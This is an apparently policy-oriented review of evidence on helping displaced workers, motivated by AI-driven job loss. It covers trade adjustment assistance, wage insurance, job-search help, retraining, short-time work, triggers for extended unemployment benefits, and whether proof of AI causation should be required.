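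A lenient investigator only makes approval more likely, so the earnings gap has to be scaled up:

effect of approval = difference in average earnings ÷ difference in approval rate

In Hyman's data, an investigator whose approval rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a group's chance of approval by about 6 points. The first factory's chance of approval would therefore be 18 points higher. If its workers later earned $900 a year more on average (an invented figure), approval would be worth $900 ÷ 0.18, or $5,000 a year.

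Investigators also tended to specialize, so Hyman compared cases within the same industry and adjusted for each investigator's experience. In these comparisons, an investigator's leniency was almost unrelated to the workers' earlier earnings, age or education, as expected if assignment was close to random. Hyman linked petitions to Census Bureau employment records for about 300,000 displaced workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia, covering 1990 to 2011.

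Workers whose groups won approval gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while training. Over the ten years after the decision, they still earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose groups did not. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from more time in work. The annual gain was largest soon after training and disappeared by the tenth year.

The gains faded only in states where training courses were relatively short. Hyman suspects that brief vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date. The gains were nearly twice as large in counties with high unemployment, where approved workers were much more likely to change industry or move to another commuting zone.

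Hyman estimates that the programme returned between 0 and 9.1% a year to society, depending on how much one assumes taxes harm the economy. It still cost the government more than it brought back in extra tax revenue.

The $50,000 figure should be read with some caution. It measures the effect of approval, which brought both training and income support, and it averages over everyone at the plant, including those who never enrolled. If half of them took part and the others gained nothing, each participant would have gained about $100,000. That is nearly four years' pay at the roughly $27,000 a year these workers earned before the layoff, from a programme that typically offered about a year of training. Hyman's estimate of the average annual gain, about $10,300 from the second year onwards, would also add up to much more than $50,000. The $50,000 estimate counts years missing from workers' records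 as years with no earnings, while the annual estimate does not.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison group. Trade income support began only after ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, so people who found work quickly rarely became participants but remained in Mathematica's comparison group. More than 80% of participants used up their ordinary benefits, compared with about 45% of the comparison group. When Schochet and colleagues compared only people who had used up their benefits, the programme raised employment by the end of the fourth year and had no effect on earnings. They treat this as the most favourable plausible estimate, because the promise of further support may have led some participants to stay on benefits.

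Another of their checks suggests that this bias doesn't fully explain the programme's poor results. If the workers who could find jobs easily had stayed out of the programme, eligible people who didn't take part should have done better than their own comparison group, but the two groups did equally well.

Timing also hurt participants in the 2012 study. Many lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, trained for a year or more and then looked for work during the Great Recession, by which time most of the comparison group had found jobs. The earnings gap had disappeared by the fourth year among people who claimed benefits in 2006 or later, whose comparison group also faced the recession. Hyman's data include the strong labour markets of the 1990s, when people with new skills probably found work more easily.

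A four-year study also counts all the pay that trainees give up but only the beginning of any gain. This affects the four-year totals, but it can't explain why participants were still behind in the fourth year. The gains Hyman found began as soon as training ended, so if his results had applied to the workers in the 2012 study, those workers should have been well ahead by then.

The studies also cover different workers. An investigator's leniency matters only when the evidence could go either way, so Hyman's estimate comes from borderline petitions rather than from factories that had plainly lost their customers to Chinese imports. His sample consists mostly of workers from stand-alone plants, excludes anyone who had earned $50,000 or more in a year, and does not cover Michigan, Ohio or Wisconsin. Mathematica's sample was designed to represent participants nationwide, but it covers only one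 unlucky period.

Hyman's study better accounts for the fact that participants had struggled to find work, so it is stronger evidence that the programme could help. Mathematica's study tells us more about people who trained just before a slump. Both are consistent with the programme raising earnings for some years when employers were hiring and doing little when they were not, but neither can establish how large the benefit usually was.

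### Weak training, small reach or slow help?

The evidence on training is mixed. Several earlier evaluations found little or no effect on pay. A 1981 Mathematica study concluded that the programme had done little to reduce workers' losses, and a later one found no substantial gain in trainees' earnings within three years. But research by Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci, which Leibenluft describes, found that training raised the chance of having a job by 10 to 12 percentage points, even though the programme as a whole showed no benefit. People who choose to train may be more determined than those who don't, so comparisons of this kind probably overstate the benefits of training. Hyman's study avoids that problem and still finds a gain.

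However these disputes are resolved, the programme's limited reach held down its benefits. Suppose training raised each trainee's earnings by $50,000. If a quarter of eligible workers trained, the average gain across all eligible workers would be $12,500, and displaced workers who never qualified would gain nothing. Doubling the number of trainees would have helped as much as doubling the effect of the courses, if the new trainees benefited equally.

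It is less clear how much damage the delays did. The Department of Labor says that workers who enter training sooner have better results, but those workers may be more employable to begin with. Schochet and colleagues ran a more useful check by looking only at participants whose group was certified before they lost their jobs. These participants' results were much the same as other participants', so slow certification is unlikely to explain the poor earnings in that study.

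Delays could leave a family without income for months, and help for communities was slower than help for workers. Leibenluft cites a government audit of a fund for places that lost jobs after the North American Free Trade Agreement of the 1990s. The fund took more than three years to write its guidelines and begin paying out money, and Congress gave it less than $45 million in total.

### Let it end or repair it?

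In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Muhlhausen (2013) urged Congress to let the programme expire. He thought it gave overly generous benefits to a small fraction of laid-off workers, and he cited four evaluations, including Mathematica's, that had found no improvement in pay. He suggested that employers may value work experience more than the programme's courses. He also argued that the recession didn't explain the poor results, since it hurt participants and comparison workers alike. This is only partly right, because many of the comparison workers had found jobs before the recession began. He also wrote before Hyman's study, which appeared five years later.

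The Trump administration wants to end the programme and move trade-displaced workers into the general system of job centres and training grants, so that states no longer need a separate process for them. In 1973, Richard Nixon similarly proposed phasing out trade assistance and improving unemployment benefits for everyone. A single system would remove the petition and the investigation, which are hard to defend when two equally needy workers can get different answers from different investigators. But the general system spends only about a fifth as much on each person's training. If that didn't change, trade-displaced workers would find help easier to get but much less generous than the trade programme's, which many of them never received.

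People who want to reform the programme argue that Congress never gave it a fair chance to work. Unions came to call it "burial insurance" because it paid workers after they lost their jobs instead of protecting the jobs. Leibenluft agrees that it failed overall but blames its narrow rules, unstable funding and slow procedures. In the 1980s, states had to apply for administrative money each year, so they struggled to keep permanent staff to find and advise eligible workers. Hyman's results suggest that longer training courses might also help, although the states that offered them may have differed in other ways.

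Supporters can also point to political benefits, which the $53,802 estimate leaves out. Leibenluft cites Yotam Margalit's research on the 2004 election, which found that job losses to foreign competition reduced the incumbent party's vote more than other job losses did, especially where more workers had been denied trade assistance. Other studies found that counties with more approvals made fewer requests for tariffs and gave Donald Trump slightly less support in 2016. These findings don't show that the courses worked, but Kennedy created the programme partly to keep trade politically acceptable.

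Some Senate Democrats now want to attach retraining to ordinary unemployment insurance. Their *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* would combine longer and more generous unemployment benefits with "transition wages" for people who retrain.

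## Which kinds of help for displaced workers have worked

Wage insurance and job-search assistance have the best evidence for getting displaced workers back into jobs at little public cost. General retraining has a weaker record. Courses built around particular employers or industries did much better in randomized trials, but those trials mostly studied low-paid jobseekers without long careers. Subsidized short hours and local job creation are useful in fewer situations, and nobody has shown what would help young people whom employers never hire.

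### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. The main American version was a small part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. From 2009 it offered workers aged 50 or over up to half the gap between their old and new pay for two years, without requiring them to retrain. Someone who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 could receive $5,000 a year.

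For most of the years the scheme ran, a worker could receive at most $10,000 in total, so the same worker in a $30,000 job would have reached that limit in one year. Anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 got nothing, so an accountant whose salary fell from $120,000 to $80,000 would have had no help.

The two years began when the worker found a job or when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first. In a state with 26 weeks of benefits, a worker who took a job a year after the layoff had about 18 months of payments left. The scheme therefore rewarded a quick return to work and made low offers more attractive, but it risked leading people to take bad jobs and still be in them when the payments stopped.

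To find out whether that happened, Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before (*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, 2024). Both groups could get the trade programme's training and extended benefits, but only the older group qualified for wage insurance straight away. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. They therefore made the same comparison among workers whose petitions the government had denied, who could not get wage insurance at any age. In all, they followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

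Two years after the job loss, employment among workers with approved petitions was 8.8 percentage points higher just above age 50 than just below it, while among workers with denied petitions it was 7.7 points lower. The difference gives an estimated effect of about 16.5 points. Nearly half of that estimate depends on the assumption that disability benefits would have affected the approved workers as they affected the denied ones. The pattern at age 55 gives this assumption some support. Disability rules loosen again at that age but wage insurance doesn't change, and employment among the approved workers dropped by a similar amount.

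Eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect disappeared by the end of the fourth. Workers just too young to qualify earned $68,630 over the four years, and those old enough to qualify earned $18,260 more, excluding the payments. The estimated gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000 depending on which petitions were included.

Most of the gain from wage insurance came from workers returning to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that eligible workers ended up in worse jobs. People who stay out of work longer tend to get lower offers, so returning sooner may have offset eligible workers' willingness to accept lower pay. Wage insurance didn't make workers more likely to change industry or move to another county, although its early supporters had hoped it would. It also didn't raise the share who ever found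 a job.

The scheme also appears to have paid for itself. For each eligible worker, it cost about $3,100, including administration, and gained the government $10,818 through lower unemployment benefits and extra taxes. Slightly over half of the gain came from benefits, which trade-displaced workers could draw for much longer than other people. For workers with only 26 weeks of benefits, an earlier return to work would save less, though the extra taxes alone would probably still cover the cost.

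*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,030 trade-displaced workers in Virginia, where 30% of those aged 50 to 54 took wage insurance. Most workers under 50 went into training, which kept many of them out of work for a while. The older group was more likely to have a job for about three years, after which employment was similar in the two groups. So wage insurance gets people back to work faster than long courses do, but its advantage over ordinary unemployment insurance is less certain. The 2024 study's simulation suggests that shorter benefits would reduce the effect on time out of work by less than 7%, but it changed only the benefits, not the courses.

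Schemes in Canada and Germany did less well, perhaps because of their rules. A Canadian experiment in five cities covered 75% of the gap between workers' old and new pay, but only if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few did. In the American scheme, more than 30% of eligible workers who found jobs took longer than that, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them. Germany required workers to apply before they started the new job, and few took part even after researchers told them about the scheme.

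The evidence for wage insurance is strongest for workers of around 50 who have lost a job permanently. Quick help matters at that age because older people who lose a job often leave the labour force. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), a paper on how quickly employers adopt AI, calculates from the January 2024 displacement survey that 18% of displaced workers aged 55 to 67 had done so, compared with 4% of those aged 20 to 34. The effects of wage insurance didn't differ significantly by education or local unemployment, so they don't seem to depend on the strength of the local job market.

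A wage insurance scheme for AI job losses would be much larger than the one for trade. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for the trade scheme, and employers didn't know which applicants were eligible. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), the same researchers' summary for the New York Fed, warns that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants had a subsidy. The government would then be paying part of the wages at firms that would have hired anyway.

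### Help with looking for work

Job-search assistance is far cheaper, and states can start it within weeks of a layoff. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 23,549 people who claimed unemployment insurance in 2022 and 2023. Each week the state picked about 150 new claimants at random and sent them a letter requiring them to meet a job coach, usually by video. Claimants who ignored the letter could lose their benefits. The coach checked that they were eligible for benefits, went over their skills and CV, and suggested growing industries to people who had left a declining one.

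Claimants selected by the state spent two fewer weeks on benefits than the other claimants, who averaged 17.3 weeks. They were 1.5 percentage points more likely to be back in work, and their annual wages were $1,153 (3.5%) higher. The programme cost about $256 per person and saved the state $2.64 in benefits for every dollar spent.

Two extra weeks of work at the average wage would pay about $1,265, so returning to work sooner can explain the whole gain in pay, even if the coaches didn't help people find better jobs. Part of the effect may have come from the letter, since 31% of those selected never attended the meeting.

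The trial also shows how easily an evaluation can go wrong. Rhode Island had a fixed number of places each week, so a smaller share of claimants got one in busy weeks, and claimants from busy weeks tended to earn more afterwards. Comparing everyone selected with everyone else therefore gives a wage gain of only $29. Li and colleagues got the $1,153 figure by comparing people who claimed in the same week.

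Nevada ran a similar programme in the second half of 2009, when unemployment in the state averaged over 12%. It randomly called in about 15% of claimants around Las Vegas and Reno. Manoli, Michaelides and Patel (2018), in *Long-Term and Heterogeneous Effects of Job-Search Assistance*, followed them through tax records for eight years. Employment was 4.2 percentage points higher in the first year and 2.8 points higher in 2014, but the later gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Over the eight years, they earned $18,879 more per person. The programme cost $201 per person at the time.

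The eight-year total is a very large return on one meeting and deserves some suspicion. Despite the random selection, the two groups differed before the programme began. The researchers corrected for this by reweighting the sample, which gave no weight to 26% of the people called in and 48% of those who were not. The first-year gain in employment is easier to believe.

Manoli and colleagues also estimate that the programme reduced long-term employment for roughly 40% of participants, mostly people who were likely to find work anyway. They attribute this to coaches encouraging everyone to search more widely. A wider search helps someone from a shrinking industry who doesn't know what other jobs are available, but it can push someone with sought-after skills into a job that suits them poorly. An AI-exposed accountant could be in either position, depending on whether other firms are still hiring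 accountants.

Checking that unemployment claimants are looking for work seems to help people whose jobs are gone for good, the group of most interest here, more than it helps claimants in general. An older experiment exempted some claimants from this check. *Effects of the unemployment insurance work test on long-term employment outcomes* reports, from nine years of wage records, that the check made little difference to claimants as a whole. But permanent job losers who faced it found work sooner, earned more and stayed longer with their next employer. In other trials, programmes in North Dakota and Florida had no measurable effect.

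A trial can also make a programme look better than it is if participants take jobs that other applicants would have got. To test for this, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, varied the share of young jobseekers who received placement help across French cities. After eight months, those who received help were more likely to have a stable job. The advantage didn't last, and part of it came at the expense of eligible jobseekers who didn't receive help, especially when they competed with other educated workers or when jobs were scarce. They concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

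If several office occupations shrink at once, educated people will compete for a falling number of jobs, much as they did in the weaker French cities. Coaching could then mostly change who gets the vacancies. It is better suited to scattered layoffs when employers are still hiring, where even a small gain justifies its low cost.

### General retraining

The main source of public training in the United States is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, which gives about 200,000 people a year vouchers for courses, at a cost of around $500 million, or $2,500 per person. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined 23 million records of people who used the Act's services between 2017 and 2023. Only about 5% received any training. Afterwards, 45% of participants returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation.

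Going back to the same occupation is fine after an ordinary layoff but a bad sign if the occupation is disappearing. Outcomes were probably worse than the records suggest, because the study's index of success leaves out people who had not found work. There is also no comparison group, so the records can't show what would have happened without the programme.

According to Jacobs and Canedy, past randomized trials of government training found no significant gains in employment or earnings, and a long-running evaluation of the current system also had disappointing results. About 40% of trainees go into low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant, which employers need to fill but which rarely lead to promotion. Trainees also have to choose among more than 75,000 courses without comparable figures on how earlier students fared.

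Community colleges have a better record with displaced workers, though no trial has confirmed it. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied laid-off workers in Washington State who went back to college. A year's worth of courses raised later earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Technical, mathematical and science courses brought larger gains, about 14% for men and 29% for women, while other courses added little or nothing. People who choose a hard course and finish it may be more capable than those who don't, and the estimates can only partly adjust for that.

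Even when retraining raises pay, the gain may come too late for an older worker. Someone who gives up a year's pay of $30,000 to study and then earns 10% more needs ten years to recover the lost pay, before counting tuition. That is reasonable at 35, but a 58-year-old would do better with a payment of half the gap between their old and new pay for two years. Someone who would have been out of work anyway gives up less pay by studying.

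In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Benjamin Hyman and his co-authors found that AI-exposed workers' earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. The gain came mainly from moving into less exposed occupations, which is the right direction for someone leaving a shrinking field. But $3,000 a quarter is a large gain for people on fairly low incomes, and the true figure may be smaller because the study did not assign people to training at random.

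### Training for particular employers

Sector programmes start by asking employers in one industry, such as health care or information technology, which skills they lack. They then screen applicants, teach those skills and help graduates get hired. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by Lawrence Katz and three co-authors, reviews the main American trials. Earnings rose after training by between just over a tenth and a third or more, mostly because participants moved into better-paid occupations and industries. The gains lasted for years in several programmes.

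This is the strongest evidence for any kind of training, and apprenticeships also had the best results in Jacobs and Canedy's records. But apprentices already have an employer who wants them, and only about 2% of trainees in the federal system are apprentices.

These results may not apply to displaced workers, for two reasons. Most participants in the sector trials were low-paid jobseekers, many of them young or without steady work. A course that takes a cashier earning $20,000 into a technician's job at $30,000 raises pay by half, but a claims manager who used to earn $80,000 would still earn $50,000 less than before in the same job. The programmes also screened people before the random draw, sometimes turning away most applicants, so the results apply to those whom staff expected to succeed.

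The other difficulty is knowing which jobs will last. In the WorkAdvance trial, which tested four providers in the early 2010s, the largest gains went to people who trained at Per Scholas in New York for computer support jobs. That was an excellent choice then, but much of the work today consists of answering questions that a language model can also answer. A provider that works closely with employers will hear about falling demand sooner than a college that revises its courses every few years, though employers may not know which workers they will need in three years.

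Sector training therefore suits people starting from low pay in places where particular employers have vacancies now. Nobody has run a comparable trial with experienced professionals whose occupation is declining. It would be worth running one before spending large sums on the assumption that the results carry over.

### Shorter hours instead of layoffs

Short-time work is meant to prevent layoffs. A factory with 100 workers that loses a fifth of its orders could dismiss 20 people, or put everyone on a four-day week while the government replaces part of the pay for the fifth day. When orders recover, the firm still has its trained staff. Germany used short-time work heavily in the 2008–2009 recession. Many American states offer a version through unemployment insurance, but few employers use it.

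Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found that the French scheme saved jobs at low cost in the same recession in firms whose revenue had collapsed. In firms with milder losses, it cut hours but saved no jobs, because those employers would have kept their staff anyway.

Whether the jobs are worth saving depends on whether demand comes back. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's short-time work scheme kept many more people employed while firms were in it. But less productive firms were more likely to use it, and when the slump lasted, the subsidy kept workers in those firms and slowed the growth of more productive ones. In Hickory, a similar scheme would have kept furniture workers at factories that were never going to match Chinese prices.

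AI poses a further problem for short-time work schemes, which normally require a firm to show a fall in business. An insurer that automates its claims office may be selling more policies than ever. It has no temporary fall in demand to get through, and paying it to keep clerks on four days a week would only delay the decision to cut their jobs. Short-time work would be more useful if employers cut jobs in a recession because they expect AI to replace people and then find that it can't. It might also pay for a day a week of training while people still have a job, but that would be a different policy from the one economists have evaluated.

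### Bringing jobs to a distressed place

When a town loses its main employer, helping workers search harder does little about the lack of jobs. Governments have tried to attract or create jobs with tax breaks, infrastructure and services for local firms. The economist Timothy Bartik estimates that a new job brings at least 60% more benefit in a distressed place than in a booming one, because more of the jobs go to people who would otherwise be out of work. He finds that advice for small manufacturers and training tailored to a firm's needs create jobs much more cheaply than tax breaks, many of which go to firms that would have come anyway.

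The effects of a big enough investment can outlast the money. Starting in the 1930s, the Tennessee Valley Authority built dams and roads in a poor part of the South. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti found that the region's gains in farm jobs vanished after the subsidies ended, but its gains in factory jobs kept growing. They also concluded that the factory gains from firms clustering in the valley were offset by losses elsewhere in the country. Such investment may still be worthwhile to help a particular place, but it is a poor way to raise national employment.

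Places hit by Chinese imports eventually gained many jobs outside manufacturing, but most went to newcomers and young people rather than to the workers who had lost theirs. The federal Empowerment Zones of the 1990s addressed the same problem by giving employers a wage credit only for staff who both lived and worked in the zone. Matias Busso, Jesse Gregory and Patrick Kline found that employment and local workers' wages rose without a large influx of new residents. The zones were in very poor city neighbourhoods, so it is uncertain whether a wage credit would bring employers to a small factory town.

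Job creation of this kind takes years, so it suits permanent job losses concentrated in one area. If AI removes a few clerical jobs from every office in the country, there is no obvious place to spend the money. Job creation would make more sense in a mid-sized city that lost several large call centres or claims offices.

### Young people who never get hired

All of these measures are for people who have lost a job or are about to lose one, but the clearest change so far in occupations exposed to AI is slower hiring of beginners. A 23-year-old who has applied for 200 junior positions has no previous wage to insure, no hours to shorten, and often no unemployment claim that would prompt a letter from a job coach.

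The closest thing to a proven remedy is Year Up, an American programme that gives low-income young adults several months of training followed by an internship at a large company. A randomized trial found big earnings gains that lasted seven years. Participants had little or no college education, so it isn't clear that unemployed graduates would benefit as much. The programme also needs companies willing to take on beginners, and many of its placements are in the office and computing jobs where young people's employment has fallen.

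The French placement trial is in some ways a better match, because it dealt with educated young jobseekers, but its results were poor. Subsidies to employers are another possibility. Italy has offered employers an incentive to give permanent contracts, but only to workers under 35. *The temporary impact of permanent employment incentives* (2025) found that employers were more likely to make temporary staff permanent before they turned 35, but the effect didn't last. In any case, making a contract permanent helps someone who already works at the firm.

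Public jobs could at least give young people shut out of work by AI a first job to list on their CVs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House proposal to tax AI companies and spend the money on jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. There is no evidence yet on whether such jobs would lead to ordinary ones for these young people.

A good test of any hiring subsidy for beginners would copy the French design by varying the share of young people who qualify from one city to another. If subsidized graduates took jobs that unsubsidized graduates would have gotten, overall youth employment would be no higher in the cities with the most subsidies. A trial that tracked only the subsidized graduates would miss this displacement and make the subsidy look successful.

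| Measure | Workers for whom the evidence holds | Situation it suits | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Displaced workers aged about 50 who take lower-paid jobs | Permanent job loss, concentrated or scattered, with other employers hiring | Effects of a large scheme; well-paid workers were excluded |
| Job-search assistance | Unemployment insurance claimants, especially permanent job losers | Scattered losses while vacancies exist | Participants may take jobs from other applicants |
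| Technical community-college courses | Displaced workers with enough working years left to benefit | Permanent loss of an occupation, with demand for the new skill | No randomized trial |
| Sector training | Low-paid jobseekers who pass screening | Identifiable employers with lasting vacancies | Long-serving professionals; choosing jobs that AI won't remove |
| Short-time work | Employees of firms with a severe fall in revenue | A temporary dip, concentrated or national | Delays change when the loss is permanent |
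| Local job creation | Residents of distressed areas | Permanent losses concentrated in one place | Slow; newcomers may get the jobs |
| No tested measure | Graduates and other beginners shut out by AI | A lasting fall in junior hiring | Year Up is the nearest model, but for a different group |

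## When a warning should release help, and who should qualify

Legislators can pass a law that starts help automatically when an indicator crosses a threshold, or they can wait for a warning and then decide what to do. They must also decide whether workers have to show that they lost their jobs because of AI. American experience supports automatic rules for income support, provided the indicator tracks how many people still need help. It gives little reason to require proof of cause, because employers who were asked about automation on an official form never named it as a cause.

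### How extended unemployment benefits switch on

Most states pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks. Under a 1970 law, people who use up those benefits can get more weeks when unemployment in their state is high, without a new vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2025) sets out the rules, which use two different unemployment rates:

- The insured unemployment rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits as a share of workers in insured jobs. Every state must pay up to 13 extra weeks when this rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. States can also choose to pay whenever the rate reaches 6%.
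- The total unemployment rate comes from the monthly household survey. States can choose to pay up to 13 extra weeks when its three-month average reaches 6.5%, or up to 20 weeks at 8%, if it is also at least 110% of its level in either of the previous two years.

The length of the extension also depends on the maximum number of weeks of ordinary benefits a state pays. A basic extension can't exceed half that maximum. Florida's maximum is only 12 weeks, so Floridians would get six more weeks instead of 13.

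Congress can also extend benefits by passing a law each time, but this often leaves gaps. Bell, Hedin and colleagues note in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* that one such programme lapsed five times during the Great Recession and its aftermath. In December 2020 a lapse of a few days caused about 185,000 Californians to run out of benefits early, and they couldn't claim again until March.

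### Triggers that stayed off or switched off early

Automatic rules have also worked badly. Wenger and Walters (2006), in *Why triggers fail (and what to do about it)*, simulated the programme with weekly data from 1970 to 2005 and concluded that its triggers failed as a way of extending benefits and that minor adjustments were unlikely to fix them.

One flaw is that the insured rate leaves out anyone who has moved from regular to extended benefits, so it falls when people stay out of work longer. In December 2020 Minnesota's official rate fell to 4.80%, just below the 5% line, and the extension ended. If the rate had included people on extended benefits, it would have been 7.41% and rising. More than 25,000 Minnesotans were receiving extended benefits when the payments stopped, although Congress soon provided another extension. Bell and colleagues found that the same flaw ended extensions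 early in 33 states and territories during the pandemic. When a state's extension ends, payments stop at once, even for people partway through their extra weeks.

California's extended unemployment benefits ended in May 2012 because its total unemployment rate, though still 10.9%, was no longer far enough above the level of earlier years. Nearly 100,000 people lost the extra benefits. This test measures whether unemployment is getting worse, so it cuts off help in a long slump. A state where unemployment stays at 9% for three years fails the test even though nobody's prospects have improved. That is a serious defect if the test is used for AI job loss, which might last as long as the shock from Chinese imports.

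AI job losses might never set off these triggers. Suppose a quarter of a state's workers are in exposed occupations and their unemployment rate doubles from 4% to 8%, while everyone else's stays at 5%. The state's overall rate rises only from 4.75% to 5.75%, well short of the 6.5% trigger. A related problem arose in places hit by Chinese imports, where unemployment rates eventually looked normal because people had stopped looking for work.

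The *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would lower the threshold to 5.5% and drop the comparison with earlier years, so the state in the example would qualify. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* reports that extended benefits are not currently available in any state. By its figures, only the District of Columbia (5.7%) and Puerto Rico (6.1%) would qualify under the bill.

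Massachusetts uses a more local signal. It raises its maximum for unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 30 across the whole state when annual unemployment in any one metropolitan area exceeds 5.1%. The longer maximum has applied since April 2025, even though the Center puts the statewide rate at only 4.3%. Such a rule could respond to the closure of a claims office in one city, but it would miss clerical jobs that disappear a few at a time everywhere.

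### How many alarms would be false?

Checking smaller groups makes it easier to spot a concentrated loss, but it also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a state checks unemployment claims every month for four education groups in each of 14 regions. That makes 14 × 4 × 12 = 672 checks a year. If each check has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, the state should expect about 34 false alarms a year, or nearly three a month. If the checks are independent, about one month in 18 would pass without a false alarm.

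Real checks are not fully independent. A processing backlog, for example, could raise the count in every region at once. False alarms would still average 34 a year, but they would come in bunches, which look much more like a real crisis than a single alarm does.

Officials could wait until the same group triggers an alarm two months in a row. If errors are independent from month to month, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. That would cut false alarms from 34 to about 1.7 a year, but officials would lose a month of lead time.

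The two-month rule would help California's tracker less, because its main figures are three-month averages. Two successive averages share two months, so one unusual month can raise both. If monthly errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the rule would still leave about 12 false alarms a year. Using averages three months apart would bring the number back down to 1.7, but officials would have to wait three months instead of one.

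In theory, requiring two separate data sources to agree has the same effect. If claims and payroll records each have a 5% error rate and their errors are unrelated, about 1.7 false alarms remain. But the state has to wait for the slower source, which could take months if that source is quarterly earnings records.

Requiring two sources to agree also means missing more real cases. If each source detects 80% of them independently, the two together detect only 64%. The rule can miss some groups entirely. Payroll records show a large decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations, but benefit claims barely cover young people, so a rule that needed both sources would probably not have triggered. Requiring agreement also reduces only false alarms caused by chance errors, since a recession would set off both sources.

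### Matching the alarm to the help

A state can set a different warning threshold for each kind of help. Suppose each of the 34 false alarms covers 500 people. Calling them all to a job-search meeting would cost about $4.4 million, at Rhode Island's cost of $256 each. Sending them all on courses would cost about $232 million, at the trade programme's average of $13,623 each. Much of the spending on meetings would still do some good, because the people called in are out of work whether or not the alarm is right. The courses could draw people away from occupations that were still hiring.

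The table suggests how much evidence each kind of help needs.

| Help | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of missing a real case | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-search meetings | Small | Longer searches | Act on one alarm |
| Extended benefits | Some people stay unemployed longer | Households run out of income | Act on one alarm, then review |
| Wage insurance | Small, since it pays only after a real pay cut | Some older workers never return to work | Keep it in place permanently |
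| Long training courses | Lost pay and tuition for an unnecessary change of career | People go back to a shrinking occupation | Wait for several quarters of falling employment and slow job-finding |
| Local job creation | Years of spending in the wrong place | Closures lead to more closures | Wait for permanent closures and a lasting fall in the employment rate |

The harm from extending unemployment benefits on a false alarm varies by state. Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, found that extensions had minimal effects when benefits already lasted a long time, as in the Great Recession, but raised unemployment substantially when they started from a shorter period. An unnecessary extension would therefore probably do more harm in Florida, where benefits last only three months, than in Massachusetts. But failing to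 extend benefits in a real crisis would also hurt Floridians more, because their benefits run out sooner.

The rule for ending help matters as much as the rule for starting it. Minnesota's experience suggests that the ending rule should count everyone still drawing benefits, including those on extensions, and should let people finish the weeks they have begun. A state that did both could start help on weaker evidence, because it could easily reverse a mistaken start without cutting anyone off.

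### Should workers have to show that AI took the job?

Supporters of targeted help want to do more for people whose whole occupation is losing value. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues for a dedicated scheme based on social insurance, in which workers, employers or both pay into a common fund. Ordinary unemployment insurance does little for well-paid professionals. The average payment in 2024 was about $454 a week, and state maximums ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $1,033 in Massachusetts. An accountant who earned $120,000 a year, about $2,300 a week, would get between a tenth and just under half of their weekly pay, depending on the state. Raising benefits only for people displaced by AI would cost much less than raising them for everyone.

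But to limit the money to those people, someone has to identify them. Suppose an insurer installs claims software, merges with a rival and loses customers in the same year, then dismisses 100 clerks. Nobody can say which of the 100 lost their jobs to the software. If the insurer's lower costs let it undercut a competitor, the competitor's clerks may lose their jobs too, and their employer can truthfully say that it doesn't use AI. Even the trade programme, which had import figures to work from, could take months to decide.

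Help that doesn't depend on why people lost their jobs also remains useful when a forecast is wrong. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) proposed wage insurance for workers facing structural shifts "of whatever form", amid fears that office work would move offshore. Much of the feared offshoring never came. A scheme limited to offshoring would have helped few people, while a general one could have helped many who lost their jobs in the recession that began two years later.

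Unemployment insurance doesn't require workers to show that AI caused their job loss, but it still leaves out most self-employed people and first-time jobseekers. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* also questions whether the system could support millions of displaced workers.

As a compromise, a state could offer longer courses or extra income support without requiring proof of what caused the job loss. People would qualify if their occupation had been shrinking in their region for two years, or if they were still out of work after six months. A bookkeeper who met either test would qualify whether the employer had bought AI, moved the work abroad or gone bankrupt. Some people would get more help than they needed, but the state could check eligibility from records it already has.

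### What employers say when a state asks

New York has tested whether employers will identify AI layoffs themselves. Since March 2025, its layoff-notice form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. Employers answer by ticking a box and then naming the technology, according to the National Law Review. By February 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. None had ticked the box, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

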